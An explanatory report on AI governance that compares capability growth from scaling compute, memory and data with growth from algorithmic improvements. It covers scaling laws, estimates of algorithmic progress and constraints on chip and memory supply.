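# Governing AI growth from computing power, memory and data compared with growth from better algorithms

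## What is the difference between scaling an AI system and improving its algorithms?

Developers can make an artificial intelligence (AI) system more capable by scaling it up or by improving its algorithms. Scaling up means using more processors, memory and training data while keeping the method the same. Improving the algorithms means changing the system's design or training procedure to get more from the same inputs. Most new models benefit from both.

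The difference matters in AI governance, the laws, agreements and company rules that steer how AI develops. A common view is that governments can control growth from scaling, because it uses physical goods that are scarce and hard to hide, but cannot control growth from better algorithms, because algorithms are ideas that spread easily. Judging this view requires some knowledge of how developers build a model. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, are a good example because researchers have measured them closely.

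### Processors, memory and data

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these parameters. The developer splits a body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network predicts each token from the ones before it. The training program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the prediction better. Inference is running the model after training, for example to answer a question or write a program.

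Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), and "compute" here means the number of FLOP that someone spends on training or running a model. Compute is a total, like distance. A processor's speed is a rate, in FLOP per second. For training there is a simple rule:

C = 6ND

C is the compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens used in training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) introduced the factor of 6. When the network makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which gives 2N operations. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, or 4N. The rule leaves out some computation that grows with the length of text the model processes at once, but this is usually a small share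 of the total. Inference needs only the prediction step, so it takes about 2N operations per token.

A processor that performed 10^15 operations per second without stopping would need more than 3,000 years to perform 10^26 operations, while 10,000 of them working in parallel would need about 116 days. The work can be divided this way because most of the multiplications inside a neural network do not depend on one another's results. This is why AI developers buy processors by the thousand.

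Memory sets a separate limit. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, so developers have to spread it over many processors. Bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can read its memory, matters as much as capacity at inference, because producing a token means reading the parameters from memory. If the memory delivered four terabytes a second, a single user of this model would get two tokens a second, however fast the arithmetic. Operators ease this limit by answering many users in one batch, so that one reading of the parameters serves all of them. AI processors use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted right beside the processor, to speed up the reading.

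### What more parameters and more data buy

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, measured how performance depends on N and D. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token on average. E is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have, since human text is never fully predictable. A/N^a is the loss added by the network's finite size, and B/D^b is the loss added by training it on a finite amount of text. The constants A, B, a and b come from the fit. The formula is usually called Chinchilla, after the model that the team trained to test it.

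The constants in the original paper were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) extracted 240 data points from a published chart, refitted the formula and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. Both exponents are well below one, so returns diminish quickly. Doubling both the parameters and the tokens quadruples the compute but removes only a little over a fifth of the loss above E.

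With a fixed compute budget, a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens. The best balance is about 20 tokens per parameter. The uncorrected constants implied about 70, which conflicted with Hoffmann and colleagues' two other methods, but the corrected constants agree with them. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* that the parameter counts in the original study were ambiguous by up to 15.2%. They reran the analysis with three interpretations of the counts, and the ratio stayed close to 20 each time.

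Together, the two rules determine the model size and amount of training data for a given compute budget. If D = 20N, then C = 6N × 20N = 120N². A budget of 10^26 FLOP gives N² = 8.3 × 10^23, so N is about 0.9 trillion parameters and D about 18 trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues similarly project that a one-trillion-parameter model would need 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP and 21.2 trillion tokens. They extrapolated a long way from models of at most 16 billion parameters, and they warn that the best model size at high budgets may be smaller than projected.

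Developers often depart from the ratio on purpose, because it gives the lowest loss for a given training budget but doesn't include the cost of running the model afterwards. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists models that developers trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because they wanted small models that are cheap to use.

The formula also distinguishes the two kinds of growth fairly exactly. Scaling raises N and D without changing the constants, while a better algorithm changes the constants so that the same N and D give a lower loss.

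### One unit for both kinds of growth

Researchers compare the two by measuring how much compute better algorithms save. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, so if a new method gets the same result with a tenth of the compute, efficiency has risen tenfold. In an early study of this kind, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown found that matching AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019.

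Effective compute is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, with efficiency set to one in some base year. Suppose a training run in the base year used 10^25 FLOP, and two developers each want ten times as much effective compute. One keeps the old method and uses 10^26 FLOP. The other uses 10^25 FLOP again, but with improvements that make each operation as effective as ten of the old ones. On this measure their models are equally good. The first developer needed ten times as many processors, or the same processors for ten times as long, and paid for the extra electricity. The second developer's data centre looks the same as it did in the base year, which makes the improvement hard for a regulator to detect.

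Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use the same multiplication with three factors in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. They assume that each year hardware yields 1.5 times as many operations per dollar, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient, and they round the product down to ten. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also separates operations per dollar from performance per operation. Cheaper operations count as scaling because they let developers buy more FLOP. In the DeepMind report, "algorithmic efficiency" means the compute needed, so the number falls as methods improve.

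The usual measure for a single technique is the compute-equivalent gain, which Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) set out in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. If a model trained with compute C is improved by a technique, such as teaching it to use a web browser, researchers estimate the compute C' that a model without the technique would need to do equally well. The gain is C'/C, so it is 5 if matching the improved model would take five times the training compute. Davidson and colleagues caution that a gain of 5 on one test does not make the technique as useful overall as five times the compute. Learning to use a calculator helps with arithmetic and little else, while more training tends to improve performance on all kinds of tasks.

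Some algorithmic improvements also help more in large runs than in small ones, so a single number can't fully describe their gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the gain as a function of compute. It compares the transformer, the network design behind current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that the transformer replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. Improvements whose gain changes with compute are called scale-dependent, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) makes a similar distinction between compute-dependent and compute-independent improvements. Gundlach and colleagues experimented on very small models, with fewer than 30 million parameters, so their figures for large runs are extrapolations.

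When the gains from an algorithm depend on scale, estimates of algorithmic progress depend on the year or method used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of models that share one modern design but use ever more compute. The models' algorithmic efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer.

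### The claim and its three parts

Policy writers took up the division between inputs and algorithms through the "AI triad". In *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Buchanan (2020) summarised modern AI for policymakers in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." His example was OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Its engineers filtered almost a trillion words down to about 540 gigabytes of text, designed a network with 175 billion parameters and ran it on high-performance computers for days. Buchanan presented the three components as working together. A Foreign Affairs essay, *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, singled out computing power as the neglected component and "a powerful point of leverage between nations".

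In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that data, algorithms and trained models are hard to control because they are easy to share. Compute is easier to control, they argue, because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because a few companies dominate key steps in making the chips. They do not claim that controls on compute would be enough, and they list algorithmic progress and small specialised models with dangerous abilities among the things that could weaken such controls.

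The position that growth from scaling is governable and growth from algorithms is not runs together three separate properties:

- Growth is bounded if something limits how fast or how far it can go, such as the output of chip factories or the supply of electricity.
- It is observable if outsiders can find out how much of an input exists, who has it and what they do with it. Sastry and colleagues' "detectable" and "quantifiable" both belong here.
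- An input is excludable if one party can prevent another from using it.

These three properties do not always occur together. A government may see a large data centre abroad on satellite images but have no means of shutting it down. The amount of text that people have written is finite at any given date, but anyone with access to the public part can copy it. A company can deny its rivals a new training method by keeping it secret, but this also hides the method from regulators. Boundedness is the least examined of the three. Sastry and colleagues come closest to discussing it when they call the chip supply chain highly inelastic, which means that output responds slowly to demand. This limits how fast the stock of chips can grow but leaves open how large it can eventually become.

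Chips differ from data and algorithms most in their excludability, meaning how easily people can be kept from using them. This is because a processor is a rival good. The time it spends on one customer's training run is unavailable to anyone else, and a cloud company that rents one chip to several customers is dividing up its time. A chip can also be in only one country at a time. A seller can refuse to ship it or a customs officer can seize it, leaving the intended buyer with fewer operations per second.

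Data and algorithms are non-rival, meaning that many laboratories can use the same dataset or training method at once without leaving less for the others. An algorithm can often spread without anyone copying a file, through a few pages of description or an engineer who changes jobs. A trained model is also easy to copy, because although training may have taken 10^26 FLOP, the result is a file of a couple of terabytes. Secrecy can keep data, algorithms and models from others for a time, but nobody can make a method secret again once it is public. Running a copied model still requires processors and memory, so limits on hardware give some control even over things that spread freely.

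### Cases that fall on the line

Several of the most important recent advances are hard to classify as either scaling or algorithmic improvement. From here on, this report counts a change as scaling if it increases the inputs (operations, memory or tokens) and as algorithmic improvement if it achieves more with the same operations.

Rebalancing model size against data is the best-documented case. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend extra compute mostly on size. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much training text. Hoffmann and colleagues later advised increasing both in equal proportion. They tested this advice by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, an existing model four times its size. The penalties below come from applying the formula, with the corrected constants, to both models. The last row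 shows results on MMLU, a broad exam-style test of knowledge.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute, from 6ND | 5.0 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| Penalty for finite size, A/N^a | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Penalty for finite data, B/D^b | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Loss above E | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| MMLU score | 60.0% | 67.6% |

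Gopher was too large for the amount of text it had seen. By the same formula, a balanced model could have matched its loss with about half the compute. Developers learned to divide compute better between model size and training text, without changing the formula's constants or using a new kind of network. Rebalancing counts here as an algorithmic improvement because compute stayed almost level and anyone could use the finding once it was published. Gundlach and colleagues class it the same way and estimate its gain at 3.7 times for the compute levels of 2023. It did require more data, since Chinchilla needed more than four times as many tokens as Gopher.

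Mixture-of-experts models split much of the network into many parallel parts, called "experts", and send each token through only a few of them. Compute per token then depends on the active parameters, the ones the token passes through. A model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, uses about as much compute per token as an ordinary 50-billion-parameter model, but it needs enough memory for all trillion. The design counts as an algorithmic improvement, with a gain of about two according to an estimate Gundlach and colleagues take from the literature, while the memory it occupies counts as scaling. The design also makes total parameter count a less reliable guide to compute, so N in the rule C = 6ND has to mean active parameters.

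Lower-precision arithmetic is harder to classify as scaling or as algorithmic improvement. A processor can store and multiply numbers with fewer digits, which takes less memory and less time per operation. Chinchilla's developers already did most of the training arithmetic in a 16-bit format and kept a more exact 32-bit copy of the parameters. Changing the format doesn't change the number of FLOP in the run, but it lets a chip perform more FLOP per second, provided that the chip has circuits for the shorter format and the developers know how to keep training stable with it. Because FLOP is the unit, the extra operations count here as compute. The same chips can therefore yield more compute next year, and anyone who monitors hardware only by counting chips will miss the increase. Gains from software such as Flash Attention, which saves time and energy without changing the FLOP count, also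 count here as compute.

Synthetic data is training text that a model has written. In one technique that Davidson and colleagues review, a model writes programming puzzles and solutions, a computer checks the solutions, and the developers train the model further on the correct ones. This uses about 0.04% of the original training compute. The operations used to write the text count as compute, and the text counts as data once it enters training, so the developer is in effect turning compute into data. The method for generating and checking the text is an algorithm, and so is a better filter for text that people wrote.

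## How much AI progress has come from each source?

Effective compute grows when developers use more compute or use it more efficiently. Researchers can estimate a training run's FLOP from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run, or from the rule C = 6ND. They can't calculate algorithmic efficiency this way, so most studies infer it as a residual. They measure how much more capable models have become, subtract the part that extra compute explains, and attribute the rest to better algorithms. Economists estimate productivity growth in much the same way, as the growth in output that extra labour and machinery do not explain.

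### Growth in training compute

The usual figure for compute growth comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models. In 2024 its researchers estimated that the training compute of frontier models, the most capable of their day, was growing by a factor of four to five each year. Gundlach and colleagues use Epoch's rate for notable models, a factor of 4.1 each year, which amounts to more than a thousandfold increase in five years.

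More recent figures cover stocks of chips and company spending, which are looser guides to the size of a single training run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3 times a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 finding that spending on compute was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. But this money also pays for research and for serving customers, so final training runs may have grown at a different rate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho remarked that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. In such a year,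 the residual method attributes nearly all the improvement to algorithms.

### Calculating the residual

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) shows each step of the method. The first step was to measure capability in a way that works for both old and new models. A single benchmark, or standard test, can't do this because the best models soon get nearly everything right. The team collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted a formula that estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty. The predicted score depends on the gap between the two, which lets researchers compare models that never took the same test.

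They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where ln is the natural logarithm. The constant k is the capability that a given proportional increase in compute buys. The term b is algorithmic quality, which covers everything that makes one model better than another with the same compute. To find k, the team used three families of Llama models from Meta. Within a family Meta used the same data and methods at several sizes, so compute should account for the differences. The average k was 0.168.

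For any other model, b is its capability minus k × ln(compute). Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Since k is 0.168, the compute needed to reach a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

The same numbers give a rough split of progress between the two sources. Capability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year. If compute grew by a factor of 4.1 a year, it contributed 0.168 × ln 4.1, or 0.24 units, and algorithms contributed 0.30. The sum, 0.54, is very close to the observed total, and algorithms account for a little over half of it.

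This division is only as reliable as the estimate of k, which is based on 12 models. The two older Llama families give k values of 0.18 and 0.20, which imply that better algorithms reduce the compute needed by factors of 5 and 4 a year, respectively. Llama 3.1 gives a k of 0.12 and a factor of 20. The factor is larger because, with a lower k, compute explains less of the improvement and the rest is attributed to algorithms. Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 differed. Allowing for the statistical error in each family, they report a range from 1 (no progress) to 50.

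A residual also includes every input that researchers fail to count. One example is distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with about 3% of the training compute. This looks like a thirtyfold gain in efficiency if researchers ignore the compute used to train the larger model. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models for this reason, though developers often don't disclose whether they used distillation. Spending on better training data also ends up in the residual. "Algorithmic progress" in these studies therefore means something closer to progress from everything except the compute that researchers counted, and Ho now prefers the term "software progress".

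### Estimates since 2020

Hernandez and Brown's early estimate measured algorithmic progress directly rather than as a residual. They found that the computing power needed to reach a low, fixed level of performance fell 44-fold over seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. That target made the measurement clean, but the result is weak evidence of the effect of better algorithms in much larger models.

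The best-known estimate for language models is *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI. As Gundlach and colleagues report, the study drew on hundreds of models and found that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The compute needed for a given performance halved every eight months, so it fell to roughly a third each year. At that rate, the total gain corresponds to a little under ten years of progress. Over about a decade, compute grew by seven orders of magnitude and efficiency by a little over four. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, compute supplied about 60% of the growth and algorithms about 40%.

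The 2024 study assumed that every laboratory had equally good algorithms at any given date. Parker Whitfill, a researcher who has since worked on several of these estimates, objected in 2025 that this could bias the result badly. If the laboratories with the best methods also train the largest models, a statistical fit will attribute some of the benefit of those methods to compute and underestimate algorithmic progress. If the small models in the data are mostly unusually efficient ones, the fit will overestimate it. Epoch AI quotes Whitfill's finding that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower than the study's, and Ho, the study's lead author, calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

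Later estimates are mostly higher. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is 6 times a year, but they got 9 when they considered only the models with the best algorithmic quality at each date, whether or not those were the most capable. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) found a slower rate, which Epoch AI gives as 3 times a year and Cunningham and colleagues as 3.5.

Ho's own best guess in February 2026 was tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He based it on several studies, but more by judgement than by calculation, and says it might change from day to day. It covers all training compute, including post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or teaches it to reason. Most earlier figures mainly describe pre-training, the long first phase on large amounts of text. Post-training has recently brought some large gains.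 Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gained as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the training compute.

Comparing GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in 2025, gives his guess some support. The two models used about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scores far higher on MMLU, and Epoch AI derives a rate of 2 to 5 times a year from that gap. A rate of 10 times a year looks high. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, appeared almost six years after GPT-2, so that rate would make its methods about a million times more efficient, and the two networks don't differ enough to make that plausible. Ho attributes much of the gain to better training data, including model-generated text, and says some improvements became more valuable as developers scaled up.

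### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

The highest estimates measure catch-up progress, which is the fall over time in the compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. Frontier progress is instead the contribution of better algorithms to capabilities that no model has reached before. Researchers can observe catch-up progress directly by waiting for a model that uses less compute to match an older one. Estimating frontier progress requires guessing what would have happened otherwise, such as how good a model would have been if someone in 2012 had trained it with the compute of 2023.

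Catch-up may well be faster, because once a strong model exists, other developers can train smaller ones on its outputs and know the capability is achievable. The rate of catch-up determines how soon many developers can afford a dangerous capability, and how soon that capability can be reached with training compute below a legal limit.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given capability fell, using models released between 2023 and 2025. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI.) For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, the paper lists the models that reached the score with less training compute than any before them, then fits a line through their compute and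 release dates. On the median line, the required compute falls 16-fold a year. A weighted average, with weights the author chose by judgement, gives 57-fold, which is rounded up to 60 in the title.

The individual lines vary enormously. The compute needed for a score of 50 fell by a factor of 2 a year, while the compute needed for a score of 45 fell by a factor of about 30,000. As *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* explains, Grok 3, a very large model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the first in the data to reach 45, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less estimated compute. The gap arose because xAI had used much more compute than the task required, not because anyone discovered a tenfold better algorithm that week. Leaving out Grok 3 and another large model lowers the weighted average to 44 and does not change the median, so these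 outliers account for only part of the result.

A comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba also points to fast catch-up. Qwen3-30B-A3B appeared about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher on the benchmarks with roughly a tenth of the training compute. However, it wrote much longer answers and cost more to run. The MIRI estimate excludes inference compute, so it counts a shift of compute from training to inference as an efficiency gain. Newer models may also do well partly because their developers prepared them for the benchmarks.

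MIRI's overall estimate is 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200, which is lower than the title suggests. One critic in the article's comments called the method unreliable, then forecast how much the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp would fall in the year after its release. The critic expected about a 13-fold fall and the author about a 20-fold fall, a small difference given the intervals.

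### What the efficiency gains consist of

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by measuring how much individual improvements contributed. They began with ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. In each ablation, they replaced one modern component with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

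| Change to the transformer | Compute saved |
|---|---|
| Rescaling each layer's input instead of its output (normalisation) | 1.87× |
| Adjusting the parameters with the AdamW method instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Encoding word positions as rotations | 1.44× |
| A newer activation function, the step that makes the formula non-linear | 1.17× |
| A different schedule for the size of the adjustments | under 1.05× |

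The improvements produced a smaller gain together than their separate gains implied. Judging by the single experiments, reverting four components together should have reduced efficiency by a factor of 3.55, but it reduced it by only 1.33. For the whole move from an LSTM to a modern transformer, the single gains multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but the measured factor was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would perform worse there than in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so the test would overrate modern engines. For the same reason, a laboratory that multiplies together the gains from separate improvements is likely to overstate its progress.

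Some improvements are hard to test in small models, so the team took estimates from the literature: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, 3 for better datasets and about 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. These brought the total to about 76, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

Their next experiments looked for it in scale. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar size, and fitted each family's loss to the formula

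loss = 1.9 + A/C^α

where 1.9 corresponds to E in the Chinchilla formula. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The difference looks small, but it compounds. Setting the two losses equal shows that the transformer's advantage grows with its own compute as C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.4. By extrapolation the LSTM needed about 77 times as much compute as the transformer at the scale of 2017. The 2024 Epoch study had put this gap at 60, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* at 20 to 50.

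A transformer built with 2017 components had an exponent of 0.089, close to that of the modern transformer. Refinements since then saved a modest and roughly constant amount of compute at every size the team tested.

Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their estimate of the typical compute of a notable model in 2023. They put the total gain over the LSTM at about 3,360:

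| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data (Chinchilla) | 3.7× | 16% |
| All changes whose gain does not depend on scale | 2.6× | 12% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. Better data or many small untested improvements could account for the remaining factor of 6.5 needed to reach 22,000. A developer who still trained with only 10^16 FLOP would have gained a factor of perhaps 20 from algorithms. Moore's law, the steady growth in what a chip can do, would bring a larger improvement, 32-fold, in ten years.

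On this account, much of the measured progress after 2017 came from applying more compute to an existing design. Any split of the credit between compute and algorithms is then partly arbitrary, because neither would have produced the gain alone. A limit on compute might also slow algorithmic progress.

The size of the total gain is very uncertain. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the reconstruction extends the trend by at least five orders of magnitude. If the gap between the exponents were 25% smaller, the total gain would fall from 3,360 to 485, and if it were 25% larger, the gain would rise to 35,860. More careful tuning of large LSTMs, which few people have tried, might narrow the gap. The figure for rebalancing assumes that laboratories followed Kaplan and colleagues' advice until Hoffmann and colleagues corrected it, but for many models nobody outside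 the laboratories knows whether they did. Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments on training data and did not cover innovations after 2023, including the training of reasoning models. Their finding that a few scale-dependent changes dominate the total is more certain, because it held for every variation of the exponents they tried.

### Why the estimates differ

The table lists the main estimates as the factor by which the required compute falls each year. The range for Gundlach and colleagues comes from converting their sensitivity test into annual rates.

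| Estimate | What it covers | Factor per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers matching AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | not given |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Language-model pre-training measured against the LSTM, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 1.8 to 2.6 |
| 2024 Epoch study | Language-model pre-training, 2012–2023 | about 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Mostly pre-training | 3 to 3.5 | 2 to 40 |
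| Ho and colleagues | Most capable models, mostly pre-training, without distilled models | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Epoch AI | All training, by judgement | 10 | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | Catch-up, including distilled models, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | 2 to 200 (overall view) |

The estimates differ in large part because the researchers measured different things. MIRI's 16 and the 2024 study's 3 can both be right, because MIRI's figure describes recent imitation of existing models with every technique available, while the 2024 study's describes a decade of pre-training. Gundlach and colleagues' 2.1 depends on comparing against the LSTM at the amount of compute leading models use. Citing the same research, Cunningham and colleagues give a rate of 1.5 for small models.

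Similar numbers can also describe different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, compares three claims that seem to agree on a rate of 3 or 4 times a year. One comes from the Epoch study. Another is a 2025 guess by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, that algorithmic progress ran at about 4 times a year. The third concerns the falling price of running models, which the essay attributes mainly to distillation.

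The essay suggests that Amodei's figure may count some gains twice. For example, a company might buy more chips and find that problems in connecting them cut the share of their capacity it can use from 60% to 40%. If its engineers then restore the share to 60%, the company may record a 1.5-fold algorithmic improvement. But an outsider who estimates compute by multiplying the number of chips by the usual 60% has already counted those extra operations as compute.

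This reflects a disagreement about how many useful algorithms researchers are still finding. Amodei says that frontier companies regularly discover improvements, most of them small and a few as large as tenfold. The essay estimates that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, better learning algorithms have brought less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. Its author admits having no experience training language models, and companies keep many of their methods secret, so outsiders could easily miss some improvements. But Gundlach and colleagues also found only small gains from published techniques, which is consistent with the essay's estimate.

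Researchers also disagree about how much of the progress is due to data. GPT-2 is a useful test because people keep retraining models of its quality. The training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, which Cunningham and colleagues credit to algorithmic progress. The essay examines a similar fall in training cost, from about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019 to $73 for nanochat, a small program that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. The essay splits this 600-fold saving into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for learning algorithms, 2.5 for making better use of the chips and 8 for better data. These factors are guesses that fit the total, and nobody has measured them separately. If they are roughly right, data contributed more than learning algorithms did, and a study that calls the whole saving algorithmic overstates how much came from changes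 to the network or the training method.

How much each source has contributed depends on which estimate is used. If training compute grows 4.1 times a year, Gundlach and colleagues' rate implies that algorithms supplied about a third of the growth in effective compute, again measured in logarithms. The 2024 study's rate of 3 times a year implies 44%, and Ho's guess of 10 times a year implies 62%. The last two shares include gains from better data, which Gundlach and colleagues' rate leaves out.

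## What limits the growth of computing power and memory?

On the estimates above, compute supplied between 38% and 67% of the growth in effective compute, so how long compute can keep growing matters a good deal. A constraint can be a ceiling, which stops a quantity from passing some level, or a rate limit, which only slows its rise. Regulators can rely on a ceiling indefinitely, whereas a rate limit only gives them more time. If factories could never make more than 10 million AI chips a year, and each chip lasted five years, the stock would level off at 50 million, but if the factories keep expanding, the stock has no fixed maximum.

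So far the factories have kept expanding. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists an October 2026 finding that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI cautions that the signs are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. The total stock of AI computing power has recently grown faster than sales, at 3.4-fold a year according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will gradually slow towards the same rate.

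### Chips and memory

A finished AI chip needs a processor, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging, the step that mounts the processor and memory side by side on a common base. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* found in August 2024 that packaging and HBM were holding back chip output. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI processors, announced in January 2026 that it would spend up to $56 billion that year on expansion, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*.

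Supply can still jump from one quarter to the next. Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. Their combined computing power doubled to the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100 processors, because the newer chips were also more powerful.

The shortage is clearest in memory. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate production. Sharma (2026) explains in *How AI boom is exhausting memory supply, sending RAM prices soaring* that Micron stacks 12 to 16 layers of memory in each unit of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and that making one bit of HBM uses up the capacity to make about three bits of ordinary memory.

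Samsung said in October 2026 that customers had already reserved its entire 2027 output of HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory. It expects the memory shortage to worsen in 2027 and continue in 2028, according to CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026). The next generations, HBM4E and HBM5, will restrict supply further because they need larger pieces of silicon with more metal layers.

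SK Hynix expects demand for memory to exceed supply through 2030 because manufacturing is difficult and factories take time to build. TechRadar's *'Supply shortage to persist through 2030'* (2026) quotes this forecast but notes that memory makers have an interest in promoting their future profits. Contracts and building schedules are better evidence than forecasts, and they also suggest a long shortage. Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* (2026) reports that SK Hynix has committed more than half of its planned capacity for 2027 and 2028 under long-term agreements, and that a new $13 billion plant will not open until 2030.

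These limits affect the rate of growth, and money can lift them slowly. Samsung and SK Hynix are taking part in a South Korean programme worth about $266 billion to double the country's chip output in five years, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Гендиректор SK Hynix прогнозує глобальний брак чипів щонайменше до 2030 року* (2026). That is growth of only 15% a year, whereas the combined memory bandwidth of AI chips has grown 4.1-fold a year, partly because the makers switched factories from ordinary memory to HBM. Once they have no ordinary production left to convert, growth will have to come from new factories and better designs. HBM also has only three main suppliers, which makes it an obvious target for export controls.

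### Why memory can run short before arithmetic does

An H100 can do about 10^15 multiply-and-add steps a second on 8-bit numbers, but it can move only 3.35 trillion bytes a second to or from its memory. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculate that a program therefore has to do about 299 steps for every byte moved to keep all the chip's arithmetic circuits in use.

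Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes n³ steps. The chip reads two matrices and writes one, which moves 3n² bytes, so it does n/3 steps per byte. To keep an H100 fully busy, n has to be about 896.

When a chip writes text for a single user, it uses less than 1% of its arithmetic speed because it does only one step per parameter for each token. Batching many users together raises that share, but each user's conversation takes up additional memory.

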